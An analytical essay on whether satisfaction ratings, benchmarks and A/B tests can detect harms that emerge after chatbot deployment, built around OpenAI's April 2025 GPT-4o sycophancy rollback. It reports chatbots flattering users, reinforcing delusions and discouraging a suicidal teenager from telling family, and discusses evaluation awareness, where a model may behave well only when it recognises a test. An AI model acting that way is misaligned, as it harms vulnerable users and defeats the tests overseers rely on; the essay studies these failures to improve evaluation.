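# Whether user satisfaction and benchmark scores can reveal harms that appear only after deployment

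## User ratings, benchmark scores and harms that show up late

Companies that offer chatbots to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Meta with Meta AI, change the underlying model several times a year. Before each change, they have to decide whether to release the new version. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from satisfaction signals and benchmark scores. A *satisfaction signal* is any measure of whether users like a system, such as thumbs up or down, side-by-side choices, survey ratings, or how often they return. A *benchmark score* is a system's result on a fixed set of test items under a fixed grading rule. Developers can usually get both within days and use them to compare the old and new versions directly.

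A *late harm* is a harm that becomes visible only after a system is in general use. For example, someone may lose a skill over months of relying on an assistant, or act on bad advice that looked good at first. The ratings and scores that supported the release were collected before these harms appeared, and it isn't obvious how much they could have revealed.

Developers also have other evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review at the time, which consisted of automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI relied largely on the other checks to catch harm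 to ordinary people making ordinary requests.

### Satisfaction signals

The simplest signal is a reaction to a single reply. In Meta AI, a user can press and hold a reply to attach a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies receive one. Hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to close a conversation warmly, so the replies that receive them aren't a random sample.

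In a side-by-side choice, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, based on what they can tell from reading them. On the public website Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and only then learns the models' names, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Developers also pay trained annotators to make these choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta compared versions of the chat characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. At each turn the annotator chose between two replies, and the conversation then continued from one of them at random, so that its history would not favour either model.

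Surveys cover a longer stretch, typically a session. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sometimes displays the question "How is Claude doing this session?" and records only the rating, not the transcript. This protects the user's privacy, but an analyst who sees the average rating fall cannot use the survey to examine those sessions and find out why.

Return rates measure what people do rather than what they report. Nie and colleagues recorded whether a user sent another message within 10 minutes. Han and colleagues checked whether people were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) lists daily, weekly and monthly returns among the measures the company tracks.

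Developers often want a *surrogate*, an early measure used in place of a later outcome that is slow or costly to observe. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But both are satisfaction signals, and the link between them doesn't show whether either one tracks what happens to the person outside the app.

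An *A/B test* is a trial in which the developer randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results. Nie and colleagues typically assigned 10% of traffic to each version and measured the outcome over one week. Han and colleagues used at least a million prompts per version because hearts are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million replies receive about 1,000 hearts, so the 28% rise from their most strongly heart-trained model amounts to about 280 more. Because users are assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would explain must come from the version and not from the sort of people who chose it. But the test can only reveal differences in outcomes that the developer records while it runs.

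### Benchmark scores

A benchmark consists of items, a rule for grading the answers, and usually an average. The items may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended tasks with many acceptable answers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, covers both in its best-practice guidance and notes that most such automated tests measure capability, meaning how well a model performs certain tasks. When there is no answer key, the grader is often another language model given written instructions. Nie and colleagues used one to estimate, among other things, what share of their characters' replies sounded preachy.

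Suppose a model solves 450 of the 500 problems in a mathematics benchmark, a score of 90%. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly these 500 problems, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar problems from which they might have come. The score needs a margin of error if it is used to estimate generalized accuracy. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 87% to 93%.

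More problems would narrow the interval, but generalized accuracy would still measure only how well a model answers questions. The calculation includes nothing about the person who later reads the answers.

### Ratings as training material

Developers also train models on ratings. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's software scores them with a set of *reward signals*, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No company can have people score every response, so developers build a *preference model*: a model trained to predict which response people would rate higher, whose output then serves as a reward. Nie and colleagues use a standard form, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response *y* to a conversation *x* a number *r(x, y)*, and the predicted probability that people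 prefer response A to response B is

σ(*r(x, A)* − *r(x, B)*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

If two replies have equal numbers, people are equally likely to prefer either one, and if reply A's number is higher by 1, there is a 73% chance that they prefer A. Training adjusts the numbers until they fit the recorded choices. Developers can also turn reactions to single replies into rewards. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict heart reactions, and added its output, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, to rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). OpenAI included thumbs data among the new reward signals in an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Once a developer trains on a rating, that rating is no longer an independent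 check on the result.

### Four kinds of late harm

A harm can be late for several reasons, and it helps to have a name for each.

A *rare harm* occurs in too small a share of conversations to show up in a test of ordinary size. A cooking assistant might, once in several million conversations, tell a forager that a poisonous mushroom is safe. In a widely used product, rare harms can still happen often. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's method of replaying real conversations cannot be expected to measure a behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a failure that occurred once in 200,000 messages would have happened about 12,500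 times a day.

A *cumulative harm* builds up over repeated use, without any single conversation causing it. Someone who has an assistant write every awkward email for two years may find that they can no longer write one themselves, even though each of the assistant's emails was fine.

An *unrecognised harm* is one that the person giving the rating does not notice, or that falls on someone else. For example, a man describes a quarrel with his sister but leaves out his own part in it, and the assistant tells him he was right. He gives the response a thumbs up and sends his sister an angry message.

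An *unforeseen-use harm* comes from a use that the testers did not anticipate. For example, a company might test a translation app on menus and street signs, and a patient might then use it to read the dose on a box of tablets. OpenAI encountered a version of this when it found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company said this use had not been a primary focus and had been less common even a year earlier.

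These names describe why a harm escapes early notice, so more than one can apply to the same harm. If the man with the sister consults the assistant after every family quarrel, for example, the harm is also cumulative. The distinctions matter because each kind of harm has to be detected differently. A tester can look for a rare harm by examining more conversations, but more conversations of the same length do little to reveal a cumulative harm, which has to be observed over a longer period. Detecting an unrecognised harm requires evidence from someone other than the rater.

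### A tutoring assistant and an examination three months away

In a hypothetical case, a company that runs a mathematics tutor for secondary-school pupils trains a new version, which gives full worked solutions quickly and with a lot of encouragement. Pupils like it, and it does better than the old version on a mathematics benchmark. But in an examination three months later, pupils who used the new version score on average four points lower, out of 100, than they would have with the old one, because they read solutions instead of working them out.

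| Measure | When the company can read it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark | Before release | Score up from 90% to 94% |
| Replay of past pupils' conversations | Before release | Full solutions in 70% of replies, up from 30% |
| Thumbs and side-by-side choices | Within minutes of a reply | More approval |
| One-week A/B test of return rates | After a week | 66% of pupils return, up from 60% |
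| Quiz without the tutor | After a few weeks, if anyone sets one | Perhaps the beginning of a gap |
| Examination, everyone on the new version | After three months | Lower marks, cause unclear |
| Examination, some pupils still on the old version | After three months | A gap of about four points |

The benchmark result is accurate. The new version is better at mathematics, but the pupils are worse at it. The one-week test had enough pupils and assigned them at random, but it ended before they could have lost much learning, and it measured whether they came back rather than what they learned.

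A *holdback group* would settle the matter. These are users whom the company randomly keeps on the old version after a release, so that it can compare later outcomes. If marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, comparing two groups of 1,000 pupils gives a standard error of about 0.7 points on the difference between their averages, so a gap of four points would be easy to detect. Such a trial is much smaller than the A/B tests above, but it is harder to run because the company has to wait three months and get the marks from the schools. Without a holdback group, the company would see only that this year's marks were lower, and the examination might have been harder.

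*Deployment simulation*, the most interesting of the early measures, replays past users' conversations with a new model before release to estimate how often it will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut real conversations off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often a given kind of misbehaviour appears. They do this because ordinary test sets may be too narrow, their prompts are often deliberately unrepresentative of what users ask, and models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

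*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behaviour. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled almost all of the traditional test material as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic. A tutoring model with the same ability might patiently help pupils work through problems when it thought it was being tested, but give real pupils the answer.

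So a replay could have shown the company, before release, that the new tutor gives away far more solutions. This is a likely cause of the harm, but someone would still have to suspect that it mattered. A replay cannot show the loss of learning itself, because the pupils' messages come from past conversations with the old version.

*Post-deployment monitoring* means measuring a system's behaviour and effects while it is in general use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, sorts this monitoring into six categories, ranging from whether the system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing. To keep the task manageable, the report covers only measurements of the AI system and the components it directly interacts with. An exam mark does not fit easily within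 that scope, because it measures the pupil. One workshop participant remarked that "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". In the tutor's case, a company could track errors, outages and complaints for the whole three months and find nothing wrong.

### Whether the information is there, and whether anyone would recognise it

Asking whether ratings "can detect" a harm combines two questions. The first is whether the signal contains information about the harm, which it does if its value would tend to differ between a system that causes the harm and an otherwise similar system that doesn't. The second is whether anyone would recognise the harm in time. Someone has to be looking at the signal and know how to interpret it while there is still harm to prevent.

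Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably could not reveal that the tutor was failing to teach pupils well. Pupils would have given much the same ratings to an equally quick and friendly tutor that taught them well, and collecting ten times as many ratings would not change this.

The return rate is different because it may show the loss of learning after a week. A pupil who copied the last solution needs the tutor again for the next exercise, which may explain some of the rise from 60% to 66%. Yet almost anyone at the company would take the rise for good news. OpenAI treats a return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but says in the same text that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Both readings are reasonable, and the return rate alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

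People can also have the right information and set it aside. Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of positive signals from trial users. The examination marks would be informative and easy to read, but they would come too late to help the pupils who sat that examination.

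## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and what each measure showed

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a company releasing a model because it scored well and users liked it, then regretting the release within days. The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short statement OpenAI published when it withdrew the update.

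OpenAI followed this with a post-mortem on 2 May, which describes procedure in detail but gives almost no figures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. People who are suing OpenAI have made further allegations, which the company disputes.

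### How the update passed review

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to training separately and then combine them into one model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. These versions could still differ in anything the tests didn't measure.

OpenAI's "offline evaluations", its tests on fixed datasets, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI says the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Nothing in the case suggests that the scores were wrong, but the company later concluded that the tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

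OpenAI reports no failure on the safety evaluations either, which concentrated on malicious users. The company was working on tests of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. No release test measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts found this astounding because Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Researchers at OpenAI were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

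OpenAI next ran an A/B test, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI reported only that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It didn't say how long the test lasted or how large the difference was.

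By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. In early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used it.

The only check that went against HH was hands-on testing by experienced staff, which the company informally calls a "vibe check" and which produced no number. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style, and that some felt the behaviour was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific complaint from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought that HH praised users extravagantly and did too much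 to prolong conversations. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding, but they describe different mistakes. In OpenAI's account, managers weighed a vague unease against good numbers, whereas the employees' account is that someone had already identified the fault.

### The thumbs-based reward

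OpenAI used several reward signals in training, and the one it calls its primary signal had been limiting sycophancy. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary signal's influence, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

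OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gives its signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5, while each of two new signals scores the frank reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. With either new signal added alone, at a quarter of the total weight, the frank reply still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.6. With both added, the primary signal keeps only half the weight, and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Testing each new signal separately would not reveal this reversal.

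In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a commentary published two days after the post-mortem, Lambert (2025) infers from OpenAI's wording that the company had trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the chatbot could too easily exploit the reward this model provided. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the employees who analyzed HH came to a similar view, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

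The effect of memory is harder to assess. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Lambert points out that to test this properly, a company would need to invent users whose histories span the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible. Ordinary benchmark items include no user history, so a model could pass all of them and still behave differently with someone it has been talking to for a year.

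In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less when someone has come to depend on the assistant and remains satisfied with it for months.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous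 version, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints don't prove that the A/B test gave the wrong result for the average user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, but those users may have been a small minority. Perhaps most users still liked it, and OpenAI withdrew it anyway because it had decided that their approval was not enough reason to keep it.

OpenAI and the reporters also disagree about the version that replaced HH. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was a version from late March that staff called GG, and that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained in public about "the last couple of" updates. The reporters say the company kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, good benchmark scores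 helped keep a sycophantic model in use by hundreds of millions of people after the company had recognised the problem.

### The harm that took months to come to light

Flattery was relatively easy to notice because it was visible in a single reply, which anyone could post online. The public took much longer to learn about delusion and dependence, which developed over long and repeated conversations.

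The first warning sign came before HH was released. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and that it was shedding light on mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to colleagues and asked them to look into it. The emails expressed strong satisfaction, but what people described in them was cause for concern, and a thumbs up from the same people would have recorded only the satisfaction.

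OpenAI did not know at the time how widespread such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Some of the people in trouble used ChatGPT for many hours every day, so they looked like the most successful users when measured by return rate.

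Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. Before he died in April, it sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

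The reporters had no comparison group, so these cases can't be used to tell how common such crises were or how many would have happened without a chatbot. They are also weak evidence about HH, which was live for only a few days. They are better evidence of what OpenAI had failed to look for. In August 2025, after Raine's parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a fault that tests on short exchanges would miss. It later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

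Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen," although OpenAI's account makes this look like harm from an unforeseen use. In 2020, people were growing attached to Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Krueger tested that technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Nobody had turned that knowledge into a test that could stop the April release.

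### New release rules and the end of GPT-4o

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can't easily check how managers weigh testers' objections to a launch, though they can check the announcements.

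GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI says it has made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

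Some users liked GPT-5 less, saying that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Experts considered GPT-5 safer, but usage was now counting against it, six months after good usage figures had helped to justify releasing HH.

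OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). It withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some people preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates demand, since free users couldn't choose the model. Even 0.1% of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people.

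Some of them protested the retirement, which the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model. The protesters plainly valued GPT-4o. Some may have lost a good partner for creative writing, and others may have become dependent in the way that worried OpenAI's researchers, but we can't tell these cases apart by how strongly people felt.

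### The lawsuits

Most of the litigation concerns GPT-4o in general rather than the few days HH was deployed. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve suits through the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), and by June there were at least 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through heightened sycophancy, a memory that stored intimate details, and human-like mannerisms. Five of their eight original cases concerned deaths. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, cautions that their motion for coordination is a partisan document.

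In one of the later suits, Kristie Carrier alleges that her daughter Alice began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and games consoles, and over the next 18 months came to confide in it about her relationships and thoughts of suicide. Alice died in July 2025. If the account is accurate, a one-week trial at the start would have recorded a user with a technical question and, most likely, a satisfactory answer.

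Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises these suits. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. They also treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement, whereas OpenAI describes it as an unintended result of training.

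OpenAI denies liability. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the Raine case the company attributed the harm to the teenager's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. In separate suits over a mass shooting in Florida, it argued that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). Families were in court in San Francisco late in 2026, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* treats whether the law can hold the company responsible as an open question.

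The lawsuits may produce better evidence than they contain now. The plaintiffs expect to search terabytes of stored data and question employees under oath. They could find the A/B test results for HH, and they might learn whether anyone noticed people in distress among the heaviest users.

### What went wrong

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's main conclusion at the time was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. The lack of a test is a convincing explanation for the flattery, because the flattery was visible in single replies, OpenAI had already written that it didn't want it, and a competitor had built a test for it three years earlier. It is a weaker explanation for the delusions and dependence. OpenAI released GPT-5 after promising better tests, but according to Vasan, the model still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI concedes in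 the post-mortem that its evaluations won't catch everything.

Another reading is that OpenAI had the warning and trusted the wrong signal. The company says that releasing the update was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. But it is easier to side with the testers in hindsight. Lambert also says that models that seem odd are common, and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about them. If the testers had felt uneasy about half of OpenAI's updates, their being right about this one would be little reason to trust them. Judging their reliability would require a record of their past objections and what happened after each release, which OpenAI hasn't published.

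The attorneys general have a harsher version of this reading, in which OpenAI favoured engagement because it wanted engagement. Lambert thinks that people who blame malice are mistaking a training and evaluation error for a plan. He writes that the people he has talked to who train models' behaviour at AI companies don't think about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries show that OpenAI's product team did. Both accounts can be true without anyone intending harm, since engineers can train a model without thinking about retention and managers can then choose among the results partly by return rate.

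There may also have been no metric that could settle whether to release the update. Lambert wonders whether the new version was a far better assistant in most interactions but didn't work for personal reflection and debate. If so, even with an excellent sycophancy test, OpenAI would have had to decide how much bad personal advice to accept in exchange for better help with everything else. Setting a maximum sycophancy score would have required the same judgment. This is a good argument against leaving the decision to a metric, but it hardly excuses the missing test. With a sycophancy score next to the A/B result, the managers would at least have known what they were giving up.

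## Three answers to the question and where they part

OpenAI could have paid closer attention to its users, tested the model more thoroughly, or followed people for longer before trusting the result. Researchers disagree about which of these would generally reveal late harms. Some think users already give warnings that developers miss. Others expect tests before release to predict most of the harms. Still others think nobody can know without observing people over weeks or months. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views, but they lead to different ways of spending time and money.

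### Reading users better

People who run social media feeds and video recommendations have the most practice with this question. They learned early that clicks are easy to count but don't show whether people were glad they clicked. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. The participants generally believed that platforms keep more users in the long run if they also rank posts by quality. Several platforms had found this effect when their rankings also used answers to at least some survey questions about particular posts.

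Experiments at Facebook and YouTube illustrate the case for relying on what users do. Facebook randomly gave some users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that push down clickbait and other poor material. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases users' behavior eventually showed what they thought of the change, and nobody had to predict their reaction.

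Users also know things an outside rater doesn't. A classifier can detect abuse in a message, but the person who receives it knows who sent it and what else has happened that week. Cunningham and colleagues say that surveys therefore pick up unwanted experiences that classifiers miss. Surveys can also be shown to a random sample of users, whereas most likes often come from a small share of them.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) applies the same idea to ChatGPT. Sheahan assumes that when a model fails to benefit people, they "consciously or unconsciously" react in ways that show it. OpenAI had language models find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then look for anything ChatGPT had done to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, ChatGPT ended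 eight replies in a row by asking whether it should go on, when it could have done the next step. One such question is harmless, but this user became annoyed and told it not to continue.

If ratings given on the spot are misleading, developers could ask better questions later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer an optional mode that they train and evaluate on what happens days or weeks after a conversation, such as whether people regret what they did or have made progress towards a goal. Few people answer surveys, but *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) suggests using the few answers to check the plentiful data on behaviour. A platform has some reason to rely on usage figures if changes that increase use also raise reported satisfaction, and should rely on them less if use and satisfaction move in opposite directions.

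People can stay with a product that is bad for them. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because someone whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe "for the long haul", but someone who has come to depend on it may subscribe for just as long. Facebook's two-year result showed that poor content reduced activity on Facebook, but not how that content affected the people who kept scrolling.

Surveys that ask about well-being directly have mostly found little or no effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and those who didn't. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey could probably have detected an average effect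 of about 0.02 standard deviations, so the average effect was very likely small. But if the change had seriously harmed one user in 100, lowering their well-being by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the survey would most likely have missed it.

The platforms' answer is to ask about something narrower than general well-being. One workshop participant's platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general well-being was quite difficult. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. This approach is good when someone already suspects a particular harm, but it helps less with harms that nobody has thought to ask about.

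### Testing better before release

A harm that appears late usually starts with something the model does earlier. The mathematics tutor gives away solutions months before anyone fails an exam, so a tester who notices this doesn't have to wait for the results. The main attraction of testing is that it can stop a harm before it reaches the public.

Tests have often missed harms that appear only after deployment because somebody had to imagine the dangerous situation first. Williams and colleagues, who replay past conversations with an unreleased model, argue that a representative sample of conversations makes this much less necessary. Testers still have to collect enough conversations and find a method sensitive enough to spot misbehaviour in them, but these problems are easier to solve. When testers find a new kind of misbehaviour, they write fixed grading instructions for it and apply them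 before and after release. Unlike an approval rating, this method produces an expected rate of misbehaviour, which the developer can publish and users' later experience can prove wrong.

Some evidence also suggests that a short test can tell us about a longer conversation. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark drawn from real conversations, checks whether chatbots break a set of design rules for social AI. When 90 of the conversations were continued for three more exchanges, with a language model playing the user, a violation in the opening reply predicted later violations. But three exchanges with a simulated user are very different from a year with a real one, and the paper says that attachment and dependence need to be studied in real users over time.

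*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which testers might find no fault with any reply. A person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the person may find it harder and harder to consider any other explanation. Li and colleagues present this as a possible scenario and don't claim that it is common. They argue that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample doesn't establish that a system is safe to use every day for a year. Testing with simulated users doesn't solve this problem, because a language model acting dependent is not evidence that a person would become dependent.

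Williams and colleagues have a partial reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of conversation instead of one didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. But they were estimating things like sexual content and lies about tool use, which a grader can usually find in a single response, so we can't infer much from the result about the person who keeps asking for reassurance.

I think the better defense of testing is that testers can use other people's discoveries. Once a study has established that repeated reassurance harms people, testers can look for it in every new model. Li and colleagues suggest such tests, including one for whether a system grows more certain about a question that nothing in the conversation has resolved. Testing would then prevent a known harm from recurring, though someone else would have to discover it first. That would still be very valuable. Anthropic's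 sycophancy test, for instance, was more than two years old when OpenAI released the April 2025 update.

### Following people over time

Satellite navigation is a useful comparison. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links it to a decline in people's own navigation skills. An engineer could check every direction the device gives, find them all correct, and still miss this decline, because the check doesn't measure the driver's skills.

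Mitchell and colleagues think many chatbot risks appear only after deployment. They call a risk *synchronic* if it is visible at one point in time and *diachronic* if it builds up through continued use or through changes in the user. For instance, a single mention of depressive thoughts means less than a series of mentions over many conversations. They propose treating a chatbot as an intervention, much as medical researchers treat a drug, and measuring its effects on people. Researchers can repeatedly give the same people existing psychological questionnaires on loneliness, dependence and confidence in their own abilities.

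*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports a longitudinal experiment, reaches a similar conclusion and calls for evaluation "built for sustained interaction, not single-turn tests". Rao and colleagues take a milder position in their NIST report. They consider testing before release valuable, but say it mostly happens in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world dynamics. They want monitoring to confirm that a system works as expected, track unforeseen outputs, and find unexpected consequences when people use it in new settings.

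Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose watching patterns across many users without tracking any individual. In their example, a writing assistant gives each team in an organisation good drafts, but the combined output shows unrelated teams reusing much the same narrative structure. This method protects privacy better than tracking individuals does, but nobody could use it to find out whether a particular person had lost the ability to write.

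The serious objection to relying on follow-up is that people get hurt while the data accumulate. If a new version seriously harmed one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users within three months, a three-month study of the released product would produce results only after about 50,000 people had been harmed. By then the company might have replaced the model. Longer studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and only 439 answered again about a year later. Its statistical correction for the loss depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out, who may have been doing unusually well or badly.

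Li and colleagues mainly answer the opposite complaint, that long studies are expensive and would delay useful systems. They say the evidence should match what the developer claims for the product, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less evidence than a permanent personal adviser. Developers can also try easily reversed safeguards while waiting for stronger evidence. This would reduce harm in the meantime if someone has guessed roughly which harms to guard against.

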